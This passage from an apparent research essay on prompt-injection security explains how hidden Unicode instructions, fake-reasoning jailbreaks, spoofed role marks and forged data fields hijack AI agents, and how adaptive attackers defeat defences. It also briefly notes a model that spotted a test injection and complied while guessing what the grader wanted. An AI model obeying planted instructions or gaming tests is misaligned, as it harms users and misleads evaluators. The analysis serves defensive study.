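Better release notes would help with changes the provider knows about, but they would probably not cover the loss of an accidental barrier, because the provider does not know that a customer's safety depended on the agent's usual formatting. Software engineers use the term Hyrum's law for users' tendency to depend on behaviour that nobody promised them.

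Whether anyone notices the loss of a barrier also depends on what else it blocked. When formatting marks stop programs from running, people complain, and the developer who fixes the fault at least has a chance to consider what the fix permits. By contrast, a model's inability to read hidden text doesn't inconvenience legitimate users. If a new version can read it, ordinary tests will give the same results as before.

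### Invisible characters

The Unicode standard includes characters that screens normally do not display. One group, the tag characters, corresponds to English letters, digits and common punctuation. A person cannot see a sentence written in tag characters, but a model may still receive it as tokens. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* traces the idea of hiding instructions this way to Riley Goodside and to a January 2024 post by Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger later reported the problem to the major model developers.

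An older model might receive the characters but fail to make sense of them. If nobody designed the model to ignore them, this failure is an accidental barrier to the second of the five conditions, that the model follows the text. Rehberger's posts describe how this barrier weakened in Google's Gemini models. He reported the behaviour to Google on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, the models were "less capable" then. From Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, they followed instructions written in these characters frequently, though not every time. In November 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* called Gemini 3 "exceptional" at reading such instructions.

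Rehberger compared successive versions qualitatively, publishing demonstrations of what particular versions could do rather than success rates from one fixed test. The demonstrations also show how one change in a model can affect many products. Google had not blocked the characters in the model or its developer interface, so two of its coding agents, Jules and Antigravity, inherited the weakness.

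A change to the agent software can matter as much as a new model. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid harmless instructions in trivia questions and tested five models with and without a tool for running Python, collecting 8,308 outputs. A model that cannot read the hidden characters directly can use the tool to decode them. Access to the tool raised the share of hidden instructions followed from 0.8 to 49.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.1 to 20.6 per cent for GPT-5.2.

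Those averages include trials where the prompt told the model about the hidden text or explained how to decode it. Someone who controls only a web page or a document cannot normally add such hints to the prompt. Without them, the models followed the hidden instructions in at most 1.1 per cent of trials when they had no tool, and in 0 to 11 per cent when they had one. The tool alone therefore weakened the barrier much less than the averages suggest.

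Graves compared different models, not successive versions of one. The study included two OpenAI models, and the newer one, GPT-5.2, followed more hidden instructions than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini is also smaller and cheaper, so the difference may have nothing to do with age.

### Protection that developers added on purpose

Some companies replaced an accidental barrier with a deliberate control. Goodside made the original discovery with ChatGPT, so an OpenAI product once read tag characters. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, by August 2025 OpenAI removed them before they could take effect, and it seemed to be the only major developer that had dealt with the problem at that level. Graves's results fit this account, since GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tag characters. When given the tool and an explanation, however, it followed about 70 per cent of instructions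 hidden in a different set of invisible characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers may treat the two sets differently.

Removing every invisible character would break combined emoji and text in some Indian scripts, so a filter has to look for suspicious patterns instead.

Developers of agents can also add protection to the harness. After Rehberger contacted Sourcegraph, which makes the coding agent Amp, in June 2025, the company quickly issued an update that appeared to remove the characters from the agent's input. Amazon Q Developer uses Claude models, and Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that, as far as Rehberger knew, Anthropic did not intend to change how those models handled the characters, which left Amazon to address the problem. Its update of 17 July 2025, as AWS describes it, required a person to confirm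 certain commands that the agent could previously run alone. This control addresses the fourth condition, permission for the action. It would still apply if the next Claude model read hidden text perfectly, although a user could approve a harmful command by mistake.

In early February 2026, Rehberger got Claude Code to follow instructions written in invisible characters in a skill, a file that teaches an agent how to do a task. When he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* says that Anthropic seemed to have changed something within about a week, but Rehberger could not tell whether the protection was accidental or a real mitigation. When he checked claude.ai, it did not have this protection for skills. A user who relied on the refusal would not know whether Anthropic had committed to keeping it.

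### Successive models in the INFUSE benchmark

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in the same harness, with 26,220 attack runs without defences and 15,604 with them. The researchers built 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing documentation, and 56 attacks with goals such as stealing credentials or installing malicious software. The agent could run one shell command at a time inside an isolated container. The attacker's instructions appeared where the agent might look while working, such as in a file or a command's output.

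Each run received two scores. For the first, GPT-4o-mini read the run's record and judged whether the planted instructions had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. It was supposed to count partial or unsuccessful compliance, so this measure resembles a hijack rate. For the second, a program checked for concrete results, such as a changed credential. The average attack success rate was 19.6 per cent according to the judge and 15.4 per cent according to the program. The models refused outright in at most 1 per cent of runs.

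Four pairs of models in the results are earlier and later members of the same product line.

| Earlier and later model | Judge's rate | Program's rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 26.3%, 12.6% | 25.8%, 19.6% | 92.5%, 92.5% | 1,599, 1,599 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 17.6%, 41.9% | 15.3%, 36.2% | 67.5%, 92.5% | 706, 599 |
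| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash Preview | 23.2%, 20.2% | 18.5%, 16.0% | 60.0%, 32.5% | 799, 94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 | 18.5%, 8.4% | 9.8%, 8.6% | Not measured, 75.0% | 519, 1,800 |

GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate step in the job and carried them out along with the user's request, and GPT-5.4 did so less often. The rate of compliance fell by half according to the judge but by about a quarter according to the program, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a check against human reviewers, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied, while the program sometimes counted an ordinary action as compliance because it happened to match the attacker's goal. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have improved just by being less capable, because both models completed 92.5 per cent of tasks when there was no attack.

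Gemini's Flash-Lite models changed in the other direction. The newer one completed many more ordinary tasks and was compromised more than twice as often. For both models, the program's rate was about 86 or 87 per cent of the judge's, which suggests that the newer model was compromised more often mainly because it started more attacks, not because it finished a larger share of them. But the two models had different numbers of runs and may not have faced the same mix of easy and hard attacks. This problem is worse for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had only 94 runs.

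Across all the models, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had only a weak negative correlation with the judge's rate (−0.28).

### A low score produced by a spending limit

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2 per cent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. Each task had a maximum number of steps and a spending limit of between $1 and $3, with a median of $1.50. A model that costs more per step reaches the spending limit sooner, so its run may end before it opens the file that contains the attack or finishes an attack it has begun.

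Other figures point to the same problem. Without an attack, Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.5 per cent of tasks, fewer than the smaller Haiku 4.5. The program found signs of a successful attack in 11.4 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's runs, more than three times the judge's rate. In a separate test on 200 combinations of task and attack, the judge's rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent when the researchers added Progent, a defence that restricts which commands an agent may run.

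Some of Sonnet 4.6's resistance was still real. In a review of runs that ended in refusal, a model explicitly recognised the attack in 14, and 13 of those were Sonnet 4.6 runs. The published results give only a single score that combines this trained behaviour with the effect of the spending limit. The distinction matters to anyone deploying the model because a price cut or a larger budget would remove the limit's protection without any change to the model.

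The 41,824 attack runs include 972 with another kind of interruption, in which the records show no call to a model. Like the rejected requests in Agent Security Bench, these runs lower the attack success rate if researchers count them.

### The same attacks in other harnesses

Nguyen and colleagues then took 456 attacks that had worked in the original harness and replayed them in two others, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Of these attacks, 102 (22.4 per cent) worked again.

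| Harness and model | Original rate for this group of attacks | Successful attacks replayed | Worked again | User tasks completed in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 7 (28.0%) | 56.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 122 | 23 (18.9%) | 20.5% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 53.0% | 98 | 35 (35.7%) | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 118 | 25 (21.2%) | 13.6% |
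| Codex CLI, GPT-5-Nano | 11.6% | 43 | 4 (9.3%) | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 8 (16.0%) | 56.0% |

It would be easy to read this as evidence that the two products block 78 per cent of attacks. But the replay included only attacks that had already succeeded elsewhere. It left out those that had failed in the original harness and might work in Claude Code or Codex CLI. The overall rate in a new harness has two parts:

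new rate = (old rate × share of old successes that work again) + ((1 − old rate) × share of old failures that now work)

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the attacks that worked in both harnesses were 0.095 × 0.28, or about 2.7 per cent, of all attacks. The experiment did not measure how many of the attacks that had failed before would work in Claude Code. If about 8 per cent did, Haiku's overall attack success rate would be the same in both harnesses.

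GPT-4o-mini's rate, by contrast, probably did fall. By the same calculation, about 70 per cent of its old failures would have to succeed in Claude Code to bring its rate back to 46.5 per cent, which is implausible. However, the model completed only about a fifth of users' tasks in Claude Code and even fewer in Codex CLI, compared with 54 per cent in a similar group of attack runs in the original harness. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from the model's difficulty in operating these products, an accidental barrier that a version of the harness better suited to the model could remove.

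Choosing only successful attacks also leads to some decline when they are repeated, even if nothing else has changed. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and attack once, and the judge gave the same verdict on 90.2 per cent of the 388 records it scored twice. Some of the 456 attacks probably counted as successes only because of a lucky run or a mistaken verdict, and these would tend to be scored as failures in a repeat. Replaying the same 456 attacks in the original harness would show how large this effect is.

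The mix of models further limits the result. Nearly half of the replays ran GPT-4o-mini or Gemini in Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its own models. The replays used 98 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but the main results list only 94 undefended runs for that model, so many of the 98 must come from other runs. The attacks were also fixed texts written for an agent that works through a shell, whereas an adaptive attacker would write new ones for the product in use. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that attack success fell and did not reach zero, and they do not present the figures as attack rates for the two products.

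An appendix to INFUSE gives some reasons why agents stopped work. The table sorts them by the definitions used earlier.

| Why the agent stopped | What kind of protection it was |
|---|---|
| It recognised the planted text as an attack | Intended control, if it came from safety training |
| It lacked a permission or a tool | Intended control or accidental barrier, depending on why |
| The container or shell had a real fault | Accidental barrier |
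| It believed a false rule or error message planted by the attacker | None, since stopping the work may have been the attacker's aim |

This list covers only refusals, and an earlier version of the data contained 100 refusals in 37,836 runs. The researchers list the mechanisms without saying how common each was. The list cannot explain most of the failed attacks in the benchmark, or the 354 attacks that did not work again in Claude Code and Codex CLI.

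### Updates can remove barriers or add them

A new version can remove barriers or add them, and there is no reliable way to predict which. Gemini's growing ability to read invisible text removed an accidental barrier, while OpenAI and Sourcegraph added controls against the same technique. The June 2023 update of GPT-4 added formatting marks that would have stopped some attacks by accident. The update also made the model less vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around its safety training. The share of harmful questions it responded to under the jailbreak fell from 78 to 31 per cent, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of a stronger defence.

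Even a defence deliberately added to the harness may protect one model and make another more vulnerable. INFUSE tested several defences on tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeeded. Repeatedly telling the agent to follow only the user's instruction reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. Rewriting outside text in neutral language reduced the average by 16.3 percentage points, but raised the rate slightly for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Developers therefore have to retest a defence when they switch models.

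No published study appears to have followed one accidental barrier through a series of updates and recorded why each attack failed. Rehberger's posts about Gemini come closest, but they describe separate demonstrations. Researchers would have to run the same attacks on each model version in an unchanged harness, then change the harness while keeping the model the same, and store the full record of every run. They would also have to start before the old versions become unavailable. Claude 3 Haiku became unavailable before Nguyen and colleagues could measure how well it performed without an attack, so nobody can tell from INFUSE how much of the model's resistance came from being unable to do the work.

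## Barriers inside the model: role labels and familiar attack wording

A new model version may be able to read text that its predecessor could not, but a planted instruction can still fail because the model does not treat it as a command. Developers want the model to decide this from the label on that part of the prompt, which identifies it as a web page or a file rather than the user's request. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often judge by how the text sounds instead. An attack may then fail only because of its wording, and a reworded version may succeed.

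### How labels came to carry trust

Role labels began as a way to format conversations. According to *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a GPT-3-era model might respond to a question with another question, because it continued whatever text it received. People got more useful replies by laying out the prompt as a script, with a speaker's name before each line. The model had been trained on dialogues, so it wrote the next speaker's line. In 2022, ChatGPT turned this convention into labels that software inserts and users cannot edit. Developers later added a tool label for the results of simple function calls, and it now covers every web page, email and file that an agent fetches. Another label marks a model's private reasoning.

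Developers then trained models to rank these labels using the instruction hierarchy that WASP tested, which made the labels an intended control. Providers also protected the labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) explains that special tokens, which only the provider's software can insert, mark where each message begins and ends. If a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary tokens. Even a two-layer network could therefore always identify the source of a passage by finding the most recent special token and reading the role next to it.

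But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn that rule. Users' messages usually sound like requests and tool results usually look like data, so a model can almost always guess a text's role correctly from its style. The guess fails when style and label disagree, as when an attacker plants text that sounds like a user's request in a tool result.

### What the role probes found

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on the role label or the text's style. They put each of a set of ordinary web passages under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from a model's internal activations. Because each passage was identical under all five labels, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. For a token with activations h, the probe gives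 a probability such as P(reasoning | h), which indicates how strongly the model represents that token as its own reasoning.

The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning, compared with 3 per cent for the user's messages and 5 per cent for the final answers. The figure for the reasoning was still 83 per cent after the researchers removed every label, and 85 per cent when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. In the latter case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2 per cent probability of being user text. The researchers also tested 200 real conversations on four open models. Even when they labelled users' messages as tool results, the probes gave those messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of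 being user text.

To test whether this confusion affects security, the researchers added fake reasoning to requests for harmful information. The reasoning argued for complying and imitated the target model's usual style. The user was the attacker, so this was a jailbreak and not an indirect prompt injection. The attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When another model rephrased the fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic words and syntax, the success rate fell to 10 per cent and the average reasoning probability fell from 79 to 29 per cent. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60 and 63 per cent).

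The rephrased version failed nine times out of ten, mostly because it did not sound like the model's own reasoning. A tester who tried only that version might have credited the user label or the model's safety training, but both were the same when the original version succeeded. No developer had designed style as a check on where reasoning came from, so the barrier was accidental and depended largely on the attacker's choice of words.

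Attacks through web pages followed the same pattern. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the planted commands that the probe rated least like user text succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while those rated most like user text succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Even if a probe responds to both style and label, the model may still keep a separate record of the label. In their later write-up, Ye and colleagues say that leading closed models now mostly resist the fake-reasoning attack, apparently because they have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, these models have learned to recognise one kind of forgery without learning to read the labels correctly. Outsiders cannot run probes on closed models, so this explanation is a conjecture.

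### Style and structure as separate cues

Edelman and colleagues found that models can be misled by text that imitates the marks between messages, as well as by style, even though the imitation consists of ordinary tokens. When they asked models where a passage had come from, misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake marks did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency.

Attacks that combined the two cues worked on every model they tested. To separate confusion about the source from refusal to do harm, the researchers compared how often each model carried out tasks planted in tool results with how often it carried out the same tasks when the user asked. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7 per cent of the planted tasks and 28.6 per cent of the user's. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 47.8 and 49.8 per cent. Opus 5 was about as likely to turn down the user, so its 29.7 per cent rate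 does not show that it resisted planted text in particular. The test let attackers insert any characters, so agents whose tools filter or alter such text could do better.

Training Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style did little to protect it from imitations of its own message format, and training it against those imitations gave no protection against misleading style.

An experiment with a much smaller network, which had only two layers, suggests that such training can even remove protection. After ordinary training on artificial conversations, the network identified roles by content. Misleading content fooled it, but fake structure alone did not, because the network made little use of structure. Further training to resist misleading content made it rely on structure, but it could not tell real structure from fake, so it became vulnerable to fake structure. The intended defence had removed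 an accidental barrier. The Qwen experiment could not show the same loss, because both kinds of attack already fooled that model before the extra training.

Edelman and colleagues also built a detector that compares the true role labels, which the software running the model always has, with the roles that a probe reads from the model's activations. The detector separated clean conversations from role imitations almost perfectly, but it cannot detect attacks that don't imitate a role.

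### Structural marks read by likelihood

Models also have to infer the structure within a single tool result. For example, an email tool returns the sender's address, supplied by the mail service, and the message the sender wrote. Punctuation separates the two. In an agent data injection attack, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for a trusted field, such as the sender's address or the identifier of a button. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests this attack.

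A conventional parser accepts only exact punctuation, so software can protect it by escaping special characters, which means marking them as plain text. Language models don't apply such rules strictly. In tests of six models, the attack succeeded in 31 to 43 per cent of cases with JSON, a common data format, even though the attacker's special characters were escaped. With text versions of web pages, it succeeded in 33 to 100 per cent of cases.

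Further tests showed that the models sometimes accepted inexact marks that a parser would have rejected, and did so more often when the result looked more plausible. On GPT-5.2, inexact JSON marks worked in 36 to 43 per cent of cases, about as often as the standard version of the attack. On web pages, inexact marks lowered the success rate from 100 per cent to between 20 and 53 per cent. Across the six models, fake JSON data that did not form a complete record succeeded in only 12 to 20 per cent of cases.

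Escaping is a control designed for parsers. Any protection it gave against a model misreading text would be accidental, and a developer who relied on that protection would have been wrong in about a third or more of these cases.

Choi and colleagues compared data injection with ordinary planted instructions in an agent running GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, planted instructions succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and data injection 49.1 per cent, so the agent's resistance to the familiar attack was a poor guide to its resistance to the new one. A filter trained to detect planted instructions flagged 326 of 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 data injections.

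ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the version of the attack that targets buttons. It gave page elements random identifiers that an attacker could not predict, while three vulnerable web agents numbered them in order. The identifiers alone do not show whether OpenAI chose them for security. In a controlled test, random identifiers reduced the attack's success rate on web pages to zero, but the rate returned to 60–100 per cent when the researchers gave the attacker the right identifier. The protection thus depended on one unpredictable value, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle that only a key should need to stay secret.

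### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A model or filter may also resist an attack because its wording is familiar. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that the attack examples used to train defences often share superficial features, such as a position late in the prompt, particular strings or a narrow range of topics. A defence trained on these examples may learn to reject those features instead of the attack.

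A fixed test, in which the attacks cannot change in response to the defence, may not reveal the difference. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such a test on Gemini 2.0. The researchers tuned attacks against the undefended model, then added a defence and measured how many attacks still worked.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, including filters, warnings in the prompt and extra training, against attacks tuned to beat them. More than half of the tuned attacks succeeded against each defence. One trained detector had flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the tuned ones on one agent and 10 per cent on another. The attackers had full access to two small and now old models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, so these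 rates do not describe current products.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the researchers raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. In a subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

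Attackers can succeed with much less information. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that revised its text over six rounds, using only feedback on which attempts had worked. The table shows the attacker's results against four defences on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
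| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls and checks instructions against the user's task | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A fixed test can also make a defence look effective when the model itself is resisting the attack. Without any added defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time, so every defence tested looked nearly perfect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that had scored well on fixed attacks.

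Repetition alone can defeat a barrier that usually works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.01 and k = 150, this is about 78 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because in some situations every attempt may fail, and an adaptive attacker learns from failures.

The attacker's skill matters as well. By autumn 2026, even attacks from that year's public competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios in which the planted instruction asked for an unrelated, usually harmless action, so a model could not pass just by recognising harm. Sixteen cooperating agents searched for wording that worked. The table gives the share of scenarios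 in which the agents failed, first when they ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and then on the more capable Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
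| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted the weaker attacker in every scenario, but the stronger one succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios within the same number of attempts, and in about a third when allowed more attempts. A barrier can therefore weaken as attackers get better tools, even if nobody updates the agent. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures don't measure how often attacks would succeed against Google's products.

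### Planted requests that fit the user's task

Whether a planted instruction succeeds also depends on whether it conflicts with the user's task. An informal experiment in 2026 tested this with harmless instructions in tool results, using 96 trials of each version. The model complied in 88.5 per cent of trials when it could follow the instruction and still answer the user, but in only 34.4 per cent when it had to abandon the user's task. Both versions were calmly worded. A more forceful version of the conflicting instruction had a similar success rate of 38.5 per cent.

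The size of that gap is uncertain. A trial counted as a success if the answer contained a requested string and the model had not flagged the attack, which is almost the same as following the compatible instruction. Some models also recognised the test. One identified the injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials but complied in 39, and its reasoning suggested it was guessing what the grader wanted. The write-up is preliminary, and a forum automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted text, so the numbers need confirmation.

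Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much each left to outside material. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for more specific kinds of request. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found that their strongest attacker was better at making the unrelated action look like part of the user's task.

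An agent's commitment to its task stops some attacks, but it protects less against attacks that do not interfere with that task. A benchmark in which every planted instruction conflicts with the user's request may therefore measure more resistance than the agent would show in ordinary use.

### From tested defences to accidental barriers

Most of the defences in these adaptive tests were intended as security controls. Their failures confirm that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of security. They do not show that every accidental barrier would also fail, because none of these studies tested adaptive attacks against an expired password or a disconnected machine.

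The expert-built defences that failed most badly relied on a model or filter to interpret text that the attacker could rewrite. Accidental barriers that depend on wording have the same weakness, as the rephrased fake reasoning shows. These failures do not show that every accidental barrier fails more easily than a planned defence, because an attacker cannot connect a machine to a network by choosing different words.

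Ma and colleagues' results support this distinction. Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, kept the adaptive attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 7.7 per cent, and defences that track where information came from also performed well. These defences were deliberate, but they worked because they restricted actions regardless of how the attacker phrased the request. A tool that is missing by accident should block the same action for as long as it is missing. Restricting actions does not stop every attack, however. Progent still allowed 22 per cent of Choi and colleagues' data injections, which could exploit actions that its policy permitted.

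An adaptive attack can fail by accident. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a training method for resisting prompt injection, tested the method against an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but the attacker received no useful signal and could not improve. *RAISED* does not count this in the method's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". An accidental barrier that hides an attacker's progress could cause the same failure, and a different attacker might still get past it.

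The closest evidence about unplanned resistance comes from Zhan and colleagues' Llama3-8B agent. Before they added any defence, the original attacks succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. Tuned attacks succeeded more than half the time, even with defences in place, so the initial resistance did not stop an adaptive attacker. Its cause is uncertain because the 9 per cent figure is an ASR-all and may partly reflect malfunctions.

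## What earlier security and safety failures show

Older technologies show what can happen when people depend on an accidental barrier for years. Some websites lost an unplanned defence when the developers of the programming language PHP removed a feature, and a rocket broke up in 1996 because engineers had reused software that was safe only on its predecessor. An accidental barrier in home internet routers, however, has lasted for decades. Four principles from cryptography, computer security, software engineering and sociology help explain why that barrier lasted and the others failed.

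### Magic quotes in PHP

Many PHP programs build a database command by inserting a visitor's text between two quotation marks. In an SQL injection, an attacker can exploit this by submitting text that contains a quotation mark, which the database takes as the end of the visitor's text. According to the PHP manual page *What are Magic Quotes*, the magic quotes feature put a backslash before every quotation mark, backslash and null character in a web request's data. The database then read the quotation mark as an ordinary character. PHP did this by default, so it protected some programmers who had never heard of SQL injection.

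*Improvements for PHP application portability in PHP.next*, a PHP developer's blog post, points out that magic quotes failed for numbers, which programs often insert without quotation marks, and ignored the escaping rules of particular databases. The consultancy thePHP.cc objects that nobody can escape text securely before knowing where a program will use it. Magic quotes also added unneeded escape characters to text that was never sent to a database, such as emails sent from a web form.

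PHP's developers disagreed about whether magic quotes was a security feature. In November 2010 one of them, Nielsen, started a mailing list discussion about removing it, and another replied that plenty of people "unknowingly rely upon this security feature". Convissor (2011), in *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé*, listed "Magic Quotes isn't a safety feature" as a common misconception, but also called anyone who relied on it misguided. Magic quotes is a borderline case by the definitions used earlier. PHP's developers had built the escaping deliberately, but they had advised people against using it for years, and by 2010 most of them wanted to remove it.

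Most of those who answered Nielsen voted for removal. A participant who signed as Johannes warned that programs depending on the feature would "continue to run as before but become completely insecure", without their owners noticing. Zeev Suraski guessed that billions of lines of code relied on magic quotes. Nielsen answered, correctly, that such code was faulty with or without the feature, but Johannes's point was that removal would make the faults much easier to exploit.

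A warning could have reached these owners, but Convissor pointed out that PHP's existing one appeared only if an administrator had explicitly switched magic quotes on. People who had left the default alone did not see it, though they were the most likely to depend on magic quotes without knowing. Olson (2008), in *Magical Quotes in PHP*, had already noted that some people left the feature on, and had called for a strong education effort if the default changed.

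Convissor proposed that PHP 5.4 warn every site whose configuration did not switch magic quotes off, and that the next major version refuse to run on such sites. Instead, the developers removed the feature in 5.4, in 2012. PHP's upgrade guide, *Backward Incompatible Changes*, said that applications relying on it might need changes "to avoid security issues", but this helped only the people who read the guide. There seems to be no published count of the sites that became vulnerable, so the harm Johannes predicted is plausible but unmeasured.

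Some sites running TYPO3, a system for managing websites, may have kept the protection a little longer for an unrelated reason. TYPO3's *PHP Magic Quote Handling removed* explains that the system had always added the backslashes itself, because PHP's optional setting made incoming data inconsistent. TYPO3's own functions removed them again, but an add-on that read the data directly would presumably have received escaped text even after the upgrade to PHP 5.4, until TYPO3 also stopped adding the backslashes.

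Depending on protection that nobody promised is an example of Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Some of the changes in model output described earlier broke programs, so users complained. But a program that relied on magic quotes for security kept working after losing that protection, so its users saw no failure to report.

### JSON requests and the browser

Some web services had an unplanned defence against cross-site request forgery in their visitors' browsers. In this attack, a user who is logged in to a bank, for example, opens a page that an attacker controls. The page can make the browser send a request to the bank, and the browser attaches the cookie that identifies the user.

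Browsers limit it by checking with the server before sending some cross-site requests. A request that looks like an ordinary form submission goes straight to the server. If the request carries JSON, the browser first sends a short message, called a preflight, to check whether the server accepts such requests from that site, and it sends the real request only if the server does.

A service that accepts only JSON therefore resists these forgeries even if its developers did nothing to prevent them. In *JSON API's Are Automatically Protected Against CSRF*, GitHub user dxa4481 recalls finding many such services in security tests. The post says their developers had "a nice safety net they don't even know about", but advises against relying on it alone.

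Browser makers built the preflight as an intended control, to keep a server from receiving unfamiliar kinds of requests from other sites unless it agreed to them. But the developers of an undefended service had not chosen this protection, and no one had agreed to keep it in place for them, so for them it was accidental.

Chrome's developers then opened a gap in it by adding sendBeacon, a function that lets a page send a last piece of data, usually for visitor statistics, as the user leaves. Chrome engineer Yoshino (2017) explains in *Intent to Temporarily Remove* that sendBeacon bypassed the browser's standard resource-loading code, which contained the preflight. Calling the preflight from sendBeacon would not have been enough, because the preflight ran in the same process as the page, and that process might have ended before the server answered.

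An attacker's page could therefore use sendBeacon to send JSON to another site without a preflight request to check whether that site allowed it. Firefox did send a preflight, so whether users of an undefended service were exposed depended on their browser.

The bug stayed open for two years. According to dxa4481, this was partly because some participants in the bug report wanted to change the rule instead of fixing Chrome, and one of them called the rule "very silly". When Yoshino proposed disabling the affected calls, Mike West supported the proposal and wrote that the team had lived with the bug "on the assumption that it would be fixed". West also worried that Chrome's behaviour was pressuring other browser makers to drop their own protection, because web developers would complain that code that worked in Chrome failed in other browsers.

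By June 2017, Chrome was rejecting these calls with an error. Yoshino's team had tested the change in Chrome's development releases for eight months without hearing objections, but ordinary releases had shown no warning, which Yoshino regretted. One developer's code handled the failure signal described in sendBeacon's documentation, but not an error that stopped the script. The site lost some of its statistics, and the developer noticed only because a debugging window happened to be open. Nobody in the discussion reported an attack that had exploited the gap.

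The full repair took much longer. In March 2019, Sidorov (2019) was still complaining that Chrome could not send JSON this way. Mozilla's *Sync PR 35593* records that Chromium's developers later allowed it again, this time with the preflight.

PHP's developers considered the end of magic quotes progress. Chrome's engineers, however, treated the missing preflight as a defect and fixed it, even though the fix broke some websites. Services that had unknowingly depended on the preflight rule regained their protection because someone else maintained the rule as a security control.

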